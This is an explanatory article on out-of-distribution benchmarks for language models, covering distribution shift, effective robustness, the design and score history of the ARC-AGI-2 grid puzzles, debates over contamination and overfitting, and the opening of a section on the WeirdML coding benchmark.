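# Out-of-distribution benchmarks for AI models: ARC-AGI-2, WeirdML and what they show about robustness

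## What "out of distribution" means when a language model is tested

An out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark is a set of test problems meant to be unlike anything in a model's training data. Testers use it to find out whether a model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems or only those similar to its training examples. OOD benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, include ARC-AGI-2, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can have very different scores on these.

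A spring 2026 evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows the pattern. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, alongside several American ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, scored 91%. On ARC-AGI-2 they scored 46% and 63%. People with no special training can solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reported that each puzzle had been solved by at least two members of the public. But the average participant scored about 53% or lower on the puzzles CAISI used, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post that works from the paper's charts.

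DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it. Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model, available only through its developer's or a partner's service. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on cloud hardware and checked its set-up by reproducing the company's own GPQA-Diamond result, so a mistake in running the model is unlikely to explain the 46%. The figures describe one point in time. On 20 November 2026, *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-2, listed the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at between 91% and 96%.

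### Distribution shift in classical machine learning

The phrase "out of distribution" is older than language models and originally had an exact meaning. A distribution specifies which inputs can occur, with which correct answers, and how often. In the standard set-up, a researcher shuffles one large collection of data and sets part of it aside for the test, so the training and test data come from the same distribution. If the test data come from a different distribution, the difference is called distribution shift, and the test problems are out of distribution.

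Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, made this concrete for ten datasets from medicine, ecology, satellite imaging and other fields. They treat data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one hospital, one camera or one country. The training distribution is then

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of data inside domain $d$ and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is that domain's share of the training data. The test distribution has the same form with different shares. In the cleanest case every test domain has a training share of zero, and anyone who holds the dataset can confirm this by reading the domain labels.

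Camelyon17, one of the ten, tests whether a model can tell if a small image patch from a slide of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained a model on patches from some of the hospitals. It correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from those hospitals and 70.3% of patches from a hospital not included in training. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and earlier work on similar datasets had pointed to staining as the main source of variation between them. These figures are dated, since they describe image classifiers from around 2020, and results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of five to six points.

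A distribution shift doesn't always lower a model's performance, so its effect has to be measured even when the shift is certain. Koh and colleagues included only datasets where the shift caused a large drop, and they list several real shifts that didn't qualify, including street scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews by new users.

### Why the definition does not carry over

All of this requires a training set that the researcher can inspect, and outsiders cannot inspect the training sets of most language models. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, says in its announcement of Kimi K2.5 that it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens (small units of text or image) in addition to its predecessor's training data, but the announcement does not list what the data contained. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, but its published parameters do not include the training data. Nobody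 outside the company can therefore show that a given problem, or others like it, were missing from that data.

Full disclosure would not settle whether a test is out of distribution, because a reasoning problem, unlike a tissue patch labelled with its hospital, has no label for the population it belongs to. A problem can also be worded in a new way but need an old method. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, lists changes of language, subject domain and task as shifts that can lower a language model's performance. Puzzle benchmarks concern changes of task, and it is a matter of judgement how different a task must be to count as a different one.

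To apply the strict definition, researchers have to work on a smaller problem. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true OOD data are hard to define for a model with massive pretraining, and describes experiments on a small model trained from scratch. The model was trained on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos, so a story with typos is almost certainly out of distribution. *OODBench* (2026), which concerns models that read images as well as text, uses a statistical approach. It estimates with 95% confidence that, for at least nine in ten open-source models, no more than 5% of the test material overlaps with the training data. The argument for closed models has to be indirect.

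For a frontier language model, "out of distribution" is a working label for kinds of problems that testers think are rare or absent in the training data.

### What testers use instead of proof

Testers can make that belief reasonable by inventing new kinds of task, keeping the problems private, or using problems newer than the model. Many benchmarks combine these methods, each of which provides a different guarantee.

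A model has probably not practised a newly invented kind of task. Chollet and colleagues built ARC-AGI-2 from puzzles that people had written by hand, and they reviewed the puzzles in pairs to catch cases where one program would solve both. They claim novelty only to the best of their knowledge, which is as much as anyone can claim. The tasks also become less novel once examples are public, because people discuss them and produce more like them, and the next generation of models may train on the results. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition made heavy use of synthetic data (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

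Withholding the problems guards against contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data. How strong the guard is depends on who has seen the problems:

- A public set is published, and any developer can train on it, deliberately or by sweeping up web pages that contain it.
- A semi-private set is unpublished, but testers send its problems to outside model services during a test.
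- A private set never goes to any outside service.

The semi-private category exists because testing a closed model such as Claude means sending the questions to someone else's servers. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) therefore describes semi-private tasks as carrying a risk of leakage, and private tasks as free of it in theory. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each of its three evaluation sets. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), entries tested on the private set must run offline and finish within 12 hours, on ordinary processors or four L4 GPUs. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than this, so published scores for the well-known models, both open-weight and closed, come from the semi-private set.

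Entrants can learn a little about the hidden tasks in even a private test set from each score they receive. Competitions on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores in that time.

One check for contamination is to run the same system on public and withheld problems and compare the scores. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reported that his solver scored 76.1% on the public evaluation set and 72.9% on the semi-private one. With 120 tasks in each set, the difference is about four puzzles, well within chance. The check works only if the sets are equally difficult. ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set was generally easier than its private one, so a gap between the two could have appeared without contamination. For ARC-AGI-2,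 the designers matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point.

If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, then the public ones are excellent practice for them. Training to the test means improving a model on the type of problem a benchmark contains, without necessarily using its actual problems. Withholding the answers does little to prevent this. Such training would raise public and semi-private scores together, so a comparison like Land's cannot detect it.

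In their 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues argue that this is already happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model was given the puzzles as grids of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, it still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the colour code of the ARC puzzles. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. The researchers say they cannot tell whether this was deliberate or measure how much it helped. The colour names show that the format was familiar, but they don't show that the score was inflated.

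A developer who wants a model to do well on a benchmark can train it on similar tasks. In 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored unexpectedly well on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark of small games without instructions, and The Decoder, a trade publication, outlined how such training could work. Annotators could write out good and bad attempts at similar games, and further training could then reward the model for exploring, planning and correcting itself. This is conjecture, because Anthropic had not explained the gain.

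*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark whose designers, drawing on a lesson from ARC-AGI-2, deliberately made the hidden games out of distribution relative to the public ones, with limited overlap in how they work. As a result, a developer's score on the public games no longer predicts its score on the hidden games, so comparing the two scores is useless as a check for contamination.

The simplest way to guarantee that a question is not in a model's training data is to use one written after training ended. This works only if training really stopped when the developer claims, and each new model needs newer questions. CAISI's three mathematics sets come from competitions of 2024 and 2025, before either DeepSeek V4 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 came out, so they don't provide this guarantee. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% on those sets, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% to 95%. A new problem can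 also be of a familiar kind, since most of the techniques that solve this year's competition paper appear in last year's solutions.

### Hard test, weak model, brittle model

If a model does badly on a test that passes all these checks, the test may simply be hard. Another possibility is that the model is weak in general, in which case it would also do badly on familiar material. Or the model may be brittle, meaning that its score drops more when the problem is changed than the change in difficulty explains. People who cite a low OOD score usually mean that the model is brittle, which is the hardest of the three explanations to establish.

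In *WILDS*, Koh and colleagues consider whether a model scores lower on new data because the data is harder. One task is to find heads of wheat in photographs. The training images show European fields, and the test images include North American ones. Wheat stands more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count, so a model could do worse on the new fields even if it had trained only on them. To control for difficulty, the researchers keep the test fixed and vary the training data. In RxRx1, a model looks at microscope images of cells and identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments they received. A model trained with some data from the test batches scored 39.8%, and one trained without it scored 29.9%. Both were tested on images from the same batches, so difficulty cannot explain the 9.9-point gap. The Camelyon17 figures lack this control, so some of the 23-point drop may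 only mean that the new hospital's slides are harder to read.

For a frontier language model, the equivalent would be to train it twice, with and without the unfamiliar problems, which no outside tester can do. Testers have to use human performance as the reference instead. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) did this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which compared models on ImageNet, a standard photo-recognition test, and ImageNetV2, a later replication with new photographs. People do about equally well on both, so a good classifier should too, and a drop in its score is evidence against it. People can't be assumed to do equally well on graduate science questions and grid puzzles, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's fall from 90% to 46% is uninformative on its own. It can be informative only when compared with the results of other models on the same two tests.

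Taori and colleagues turned that comparison into a measure. They point out that the score on the shifted test mixes two things, since a generally better model will do better there too. Effective robustness takes the general part out:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ gives the shifted-test accuracy expected for a given standard-test accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by fitting a line, on a logarithmic scale, through the results of 78 ordinary ImageNet models. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model below it loses more accuracy on the shifted test than ordinary models with the same standard-test accuracy.

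Suppose the line fitted to results from many models is "expected unfamiliar score = 1.5 × familiar score − 65", in percentage points. Model A scores 90 on the familiar test and 55 on the unfamiliar one, while model B scores 60 and 27. Their raw drops are similar, at 35 and 33 points, and A scores far higher on the unfamiliar test. But the expected unfamiliar scores are 70 for A and 25 for B, so A's effective robustness is 55 − 70 = −15 and B's is 27 − 25 = +2. A is more brittle than B despite its higher scores, since B's 27 is about what a model of its general standard should get.

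When Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 204 image models, most apparent gains in robustness were gains in general accuracy. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. Two models trained on the same 300 million Google images had effective robustness of +1.1 and −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. High effective robustness is also not enough to recommend a model. Models hardened against deliberate image tampering averaged +6.7 points on one set of video frames, but hardening one common type of network lowered its accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

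The formula can be applied to CAISI's two models, with GPQA-Diamond as the familiar test and ARC-AGI-2 as the unfamiliar one. Their GPQA-Diamond scores, 90% and 91%, are so close that almost any sensible line predicts nearly the same ARC-AGI-2 score for both. Their effective robustness therefore differs by roughly the full 17-point gap in their ARC-AGI-2 scores. Two models are too few to establish where the line runs, so DeepSeek V4 Pro may be below it, or Claude Opus 4.6 above it.

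The result also depends on which familiar test is used for comparison. Across all nine of its benchmarks, CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, on a scale where 200 points mean three times the odds of solving a task. Claude's overall odds were therefore about three times DeepSeek's, while the ARC-AGI-2 scores of 63% and 46% give about twice the odds. The comparison is rough, because averaging over easy and hard puzzles tends to shrink such a ratio and the overall rating includes ARC-AGI-2. It still suggests that DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on the puzzles as its overall rating would predict, and that its result on the science questions is the unusual one.

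If the answers to a familiar test have leaked into a model's training data, or the developer has trained to that test, $\mathrm{acc}_1$ rises and so does the predicted score. The model then shows negative effective robustness even if it handles unfamiliar problems as well as its peers. Training to the unfamiliar test raises effective robustness and can make a brittle model look robust. A low score on ARC-AGI-2 or WeirdML alone cannot prove brittleness, because brittleness is a drop relative to performance on familiar problems. Showing brittleness also requires a familiar-test score that is not inflated by leaks or targeted training, enough other models to fit the line, and some reason to think that the unfamiliar test is not just harder for everyone.

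## ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles withheld from the public

ARC-AGI-2 is the second edition of a puzzle collection that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle, or task, has a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

### How a task works

A grid can be as small as one cell and as large as 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see the values as colours, while language models usually receive them as digits. Most tasks have about three demonstration pairs and one or two test grids. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a toy task small enough to print in full. Its three demonstrations are

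$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\6&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}6&6\\6&6\end{pmatrix}$$

and its test grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}\to\;?$$

Each demonstration starts with one non-zero cell and ends with that cell's value in every cell. The starting cell's position doesn't matter, since it is at the top left in one demonstration and at the bottom left in the other two, so the answer is a grid of four 8s. No demonstration input contains an 8 or has a non-zero value in the bottom right corner, so a solver that only looked for a matching example would fail.

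Real ARC-AGI-2 tasks need a longer chain of inferences. In task e3721c99, from the public evaluation set, the grid contains coloured rectangles with holes in them and other shapes that also have holes. A person might solve it like this:

1. Compare the demonstration inputs with their outputs, and notice that the shapes have taken on new colours.
2. Look for whatever decides the new colour, and find that a shape always matches the rectangle that has the same number of holes. The rectangles are a legend.
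3. Read the legend in the test grid. Suppose a red rectangle has one hole and a blue one has two.
4. Count the holes in each remaining shape and colour it accordingly, so that a shape with two holes becomes blue.

Nothing in the grid marks the rectangles as a legend, and AI systems failed at step 2 when the benchmark came out. ARC Prize (2025) reported in its launch announcement that the systems checked such grids for symmetry and mirroring, and even recognised connecting elements, but didn't treat the symbols as standing for anything.

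To solve a task, a solver has to choose the height and width of the output and get every cell right for every test grid, according to ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the repository that holds the public tasks. The annual competition is a little more lenient. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* describes a final score averaged over test grids, so getting one of a task's two test grids right earns partial credit.

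People and machines get two attempts at each test grid because some tasks are ambiguous. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes an example from the older benchmark, task 3a301edc, where the solver must decide how thick a border to draw. One rule takes the thickness from the geometry of the inner shape, another calculates it arithmetically, and both fit all five demonstrations. On the test grid, where the inner shape is a 4 × 4 square, the geometric rule gives a border of four cells and the arithmetic rule gives five. The right answer is four, but the demonstrations alone don't establish that. A solver who had thought of both rules could submit both answers.

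The tasks come in four sets:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone | Practice, with tasks from very easy to very hard |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize, its competition host and the model services under test | Leaderboard, and standings during a competition |
| Private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize and its competition host | Final competition results |

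ARC Prize publishes a cost per task beside each score because it argues that an exhaustive search would eventually solve any task, and that intelligence is partly the ability to solve tasks without one. It put the human cost at $17 per task, which covers participants' attendance fees and a $5 reward for each solution, and guessed that $2 to $5 would be closer to the true minimum. The AI systems in the same launch table cost from 8 cents per task, for a score of 0.3%, to about $200, for an estimated 4%.

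### Why the designers replaced ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 had the same format, and AI systems did poorly on it for about five years. The winner of its first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks. By early 2024 the best score was only about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. At the end of 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

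Chollet and colleagues had begun work on a successor in late 2021, partly because brute force could solve so many of the old tasks. The dominant method in 2020 was to write a library of simple grid operations, such as rotating, mirroring or recolouring, and have a computer try combinations until one reproduced all the demonstrations. A library of $k$ operations gives $k^d$ programs of $d$ steps, so 100 operations give 10,000 two-step programs, which a computer can check in moments, and a trillion six-step programs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, estimates that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks require only one or two steps. When Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries from 2020, they found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, so nearly half the test was open to a method that involves little abstract reasoning.

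For ARC-AGI-2 the designers removed every task that an entrant had solved in 2020 from the evaluation sets. They also wrote new tasks whose rules are harder to reach by search:

- Several rules apply at once. In task 898e7135, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole of the same shape.
- Each step depends on the one before. In task cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and the position of each depends on where the last one went.
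- Context changes the rule. In task b5ca7ac4, the solver stacks shapes at the side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline decides which side.

The redesign lowered the scores of existing methods, as intended. The winning program from 2020 scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2's. The winning entry from 2024 fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, had similar drops. For example, o3 at its medium setting fell from 53.0% to 3.0%.

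The designers chose the new task types after studying where the reasoning systems of the time went wrong, which partly explains the low opening scores. Those scores show that the designers had found real weaknesses, but they don't measure how far AI lagged behind people in general, because the designers didn't also select tasks that were hard for humans and easy for machines.

### The human study

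Because the designers wanted tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, they needed evidence that people could do them. Between November 2024 and May 2025, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people, up to 34 at a time, at computers in a San Diego conference room. The participants, who came from a wide range of occupations, received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, many of which the designers later discarded. Of these attempts, 62% succeeded, and the median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes. Neither occupation nor self-reported skill at mathematics, programming or puzzles was clearly related to success.

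A task could enter the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. The "human panel" score of 100% listed beside the models' scores is based on this rule and doesn't mean that anyone has solved all the tasks. The 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1 was one person's result on the private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* objects that listing the two figures together makes the newer test look easier for people, when it is harder.

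The average person's score on ARC-AGI-2 is uncertain. ARC Prize gave 60% at launch and gives 66% for the public evaluation tasks in its repository. The forum author estimated 53% or lower for the semi-private tasks by dividing an average of 4.8 solvers per task by nine or ten people. That number of people is questionable. Chollet and colleagues report an average of nine or ten people per task across all the tasks they tested, but they also report that between two and ten people attempted each final task. If about seven people attempted the typical semi-private task, 4.8 solvers would mean an average close to 66%.

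The study's design also lowered the average. People had a fixed amount of time and earned money for each solution, so they had an incentive to abandon hard tasks. The study counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, even if the person then gave up. A person with unlimited time would probably score higher.

The two-solver rule is a weaker filter than it sounds. Suppose only one person in nine is able to solve a task, and nine people try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

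$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{9}-9\cdot\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{8}\approx 0.26$$

so about a quarter of such tasks would pass. The forum author suspected that some of the tasks with few solvers have more than one defensible answer, which would put a ceiling on any score. Later results count against this. A model couldn't solve 95% of the set if many of the answers were a matter of luck, unless it had learned the designers' preferences from their public tasks.

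### The best single models, from 3.0% to 95.8%

Closed models' scores rose from almost zero to nearly the maximum in eighteen months. The table lists the top scores for models used without additional software to check or combine their answers.

| Date | Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | OpenAI | 3.0% |
| Early December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 37.6% |
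| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (X-High) | OpenAI | 52.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google | 84.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | OpenAI | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 95.8% |

The starting score of 3.0% came from o3 at medium effort and is indistinguishable from zero, because Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post that quotes ARC Prize's write-up, the high-compute versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini failed to respond or timed out on most tasks. ARC Prize had estimated that the high-compute version of the earlier o3 preview might reach 15% to 20%, at thousands of dollars per task. Some of the later rise in scores may therefore have come from models becoming able to finish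 a long chain of reasoning at an affordable price. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 was solving more than half the tasks at $1.90 each.

IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor that tracks the scores on its blog, reports early 2026 scores of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (released in March), and 69% to 75% for Claude Opus 4.6. The same Claude model scored 63% in CAISI's evaluation, so a difference of several points between two tables may come from how each tester ran the model.

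The scores from June onwards come from ARC Prize's results page and are close to the maximum. The set has 120 tasks, so each is worth 0.83 percentage points. GPT-6.2 leads GPT-6 by one task and GPT-5.6 by four. The forum author who criticised the human baseline had predicted that no system would ever score above 95%.

"Single model" is a loose category for closed systems, because users can't tell how many candidate solutions the service produced and rejected before answering. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model reasons for much longer, used 138,000 on the same task.

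### Systems built around a model

Outside developers can do the producing and rejecting themselves, with software that calls a model repeatedly. ARC Prize calls these systems refinements. They exploit a convenient property of the puzzles, which is that a proposed rule can be checked without knowing the answer. If the demonstrations are the pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and the test grid is $x^*$, the system looks for a program $f$ with

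$$f(x_i)=y_i\quad\text{for every } i=1,\dots,n$$

and submits $f(x^*)$. Whenever $f$ gets a demonstration wrong, the system can show the model the error and ask for a correction.

The best-known example comes from Poetiq, an AI start-up. Poetiq's software has a language model write code for each task, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix the errors (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). It then combines several independent runs. On 5 December 2025, ARC Prize verified that the system scored 54% using Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 31% on its own. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. In its review of the year's competition, ARC Prize (2025) listed the result separately from that of the best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, and predicted that developers would eventually build such loops into their own services.

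By the end of that month, Poetiq had reported 75% on the public evaluation set with GPT-5.2, at under $8 per task. IntuitionLabs lists higher scores for systems by Confluence Lab (97.9%) and Imbue (95.1%). These scores are hard to compare with the single-model scores because results on public and semi-private tasks are not equally strong evidence.

Checking against the demonstrations helps only if the right rule is among the candidates and the system can recognise it. Land's solver generates many candidates in several forms and has a model judge their reasoning. It left 39 test grids unsolved on the public evaluation set. Land found that the solver produced no correct candidate for 21 of them, produced the right answer but chose a different one for 17, and stopped too early on the last. Such selection errors are to be expected in tasks like the border puzzle, where a wrong rule can pass every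 available check.

A second kind of refinement changes the model for each task. In test-time training, the software hides one demonstration's output and trains the model to predict it from the others, with rotated and recoloured copies as extra training data. The model then predicts the output for the real test grid. NVARC, the Nvidia team that won the 2025 competition, used this method with a model of at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading system. It scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per task.

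ARC-AGI-2 is far from solved under the competition's limits on hardware and time. Nobody won the 2025 grand prize for scoring 85% on the private set, and the 2026 competition offers a $150,000 bonus for the same score. Chollet and colleagues think that closing the remaining gap in accuracy is mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the gap in efficiency still needs new scientific ideas.

### The argument from knowledge-dependent overfitting

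ARC Prize doubts that the high scores reflect the ability its benchmark was meant to measure. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning a pattern that applies to new ones, and a hidden test set normally exposes this. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues describe a new form they call knowledge-dependent overfitting, in which a model can do well even on hidden tasks.

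According to the report, reasoning models can handle problems some distance from anything in their training data if the underlying model knows the general domain well and answers can be checked. Answers to grid puzzles can be checked, and because the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, a model with enough practice on such puzzles has to adapt only slightly to solve them.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could produce such practice on a large scale. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program verifies the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to the correct ones. Repeating the cycle can yield millions of tasks. Researchers have been building the components in public for years. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) recounts that the re-arc project built generators that produce unlimited new instances of the rules in ARC-AGI-1's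 training tasks. BARC used a language model to write generators for new rules, and NVARC trained its grid model on 3.26 million samples derived from synthetic puzzles.

ARC Prize's direct evidence that a leading model had absorbed such material is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC colour names for the digits 3 and 6. The match is unlikely to be chance, since a model assigning ten colour names to ten digits at random would get both right about once in 90 tries. But ARC puzzles have been on the web with their standard colours since 2019, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages without any special training. Knowing the code also doesn't reveal a task's rule.

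### The case that it is still generalisation

The opposing case is that a model must work out a rule from about three examples to produce the exact output for a hidden task, even if practice has taught it which kinds of rule to expect. The designers removed tasks with overlapping solutions, so the model can't reuse a complete rule from a public task. Guessing is hopeless, since even a 10 × 10 grid can be filled in $10^{100}$ ways.

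Results from before the reasoning models suggest that practice alone didn't help much. ARC Prize's guide reports that prompting a conventional language model solved under 5% of tasks, and that training a leading one on millions of synthetic puzzles raised this only to about 10%. A system that also trained on each task's demonstrations reached 34%. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although the web was full of ARC material by then. These results are good evidence that familiarity with the puzzles isn't enough, but weaker evidence against the mechanism ARC Prize has in mind, in which the model trains on successful reasoning as well as on puzzles and answers.

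CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is at the other extreme, with no practice at all. It starts from a network with random parameters and trains it on a single task, with no other data. Its only prior knowledge is what its designers built into the network. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The demonstrations alone are evidently enough to solve a good share of the older tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 result is within the noise, so the leading models must owe most of their success there to something they learned beforehand. It is unclear from the scores how much of that is general reasoning and how much is experience with grid puzzles.

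A model may also produce a correct grid without fully grasping the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) takes training tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and adds five checks on each rule: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the correct output grid in 89.1% of cases but passed all five checks in only 58.2%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 87.6% and 37.6%. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, produced the correct grid in only 63.4% of cases but passed all five checks in 38.6%, about as often as Claude.

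These results need a generous reading because a model can slip on any of the five checks. If Gemini's passes on each check had been independent, it would have passed all five only 40.0% of the time. It actually did so 58.2% of the time, so its successes cluster on the same tasks, as they would if it had understood some rules and not others. All three models fit that pattern to some degree. The test used low effort settings for Gemini and Claude, and the tasks have been public since 2019, so it can't show how the models would perform on hidden tasks at full effort.

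Much of the disagreement is about what counts as unfamiliar. Each hidden task has a rule the model has probably never seen, so solving it requires generalising to a new rule. But the format, the typical objects and the kinds of rules the designers favour are all public, and a model trained on them is no longer working outside its training distribution in the sense that matters for an OOD benchmark. It is generalising to a new example of a familiar kind of task, as a radiologist does when reading a new patient's scan.

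High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore evidence that the leading closed models can infer new rules within a kind of puzzle they may know well. Measuring how far this skill extends beyond grid puzzles requires a different test. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks but scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Overfitting to grid puzzles is only one possible reason for the difference, because the games also require exploration and penalise wasted moves. OpenAI's next models closed the gap within months.

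## WeirdML: unfamiliar machine-learning problems solved in code

WeirdML gives a language model a description of a small, odd dataset and asks it to write a program that learns from the data. Håvard Tveit Ihle built and runs the benchmark. According to The Glitchatorio's podcast episode *Saturated*, he works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, but WeirdML began as a personal side project without funding from his employer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, now pays for access to the models, and the research institute Epoch AI includes the results in its public collection of benchmarks.

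In every task, the language model writes a program that trains a second, much smaller model on the dataset. The small model faces no distribution shift, because its training and test data follow the same distribution. The language model, however, has to find a method for a problem it has probably never seen.

### How a run works

The benchmark's own page, *WeirdML*, describes an automated pipeline:

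1. The language model reads a prompt that explains the data and the goal, with a short example program that loads the data and saves predictions.
2. It writes a complete program using PyTorch, a standard Python library for training neural networks.
3. The pipeline runs the program in a container, an isolated environment with one 12 GB graphics processor (GPU) and a limit of 120 seconds.
4. The pipeline compares the program's predictions with hidden test labels.
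5. The language model sees the test accuracy and whatever the program printed, and tries again.

A run consists of five submissions, so the model gets four rounds of feedback. Each submission starts from scratch and has no internet access. The small GPU limits only the program, because the language model runs elsewhere, usually on its developer's servers.

The score for a run is the accuracy of its best submission. Ihle averages this over all of a model's runs on a task, and then over tasks. If $a_{t,r,s}$ is the accuracy of submission $s$ in run $r$ on task $t$, with $R$ runs per task and $T$ tasks, the final score is

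$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\max_{1\le s\le 5}a_{t,r,s}$$

Here is an invented example with two tasks and two runs of each, where 0 stands for a program that crashed:

| Task | Run | Accuracy of the five submissions (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0, 45, 62, 58, 71 | 71 |
| A | 2 | 40, 55, 55, 0, 49 | 55 |
| B | 1 | 88, 90, 0, 86, 89 | 90 |
| B | 2 | 0, 0, 70, 84, 81 | 84 |

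The model scores 63% on task A and 87% on task B, so its final score is 75%. A crash only uses up one of its five chances.

### Shapes (Hard), worked through

In the Shapes (Hard) task, each example is a list of 512 points in a square. Some of the points lie along a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The shape's position, angle and size are random. The program trains on 1,000 labelled examples and then has to identify the shape in 1,000 new ones. Guessing among the five shapes scores about 20%.

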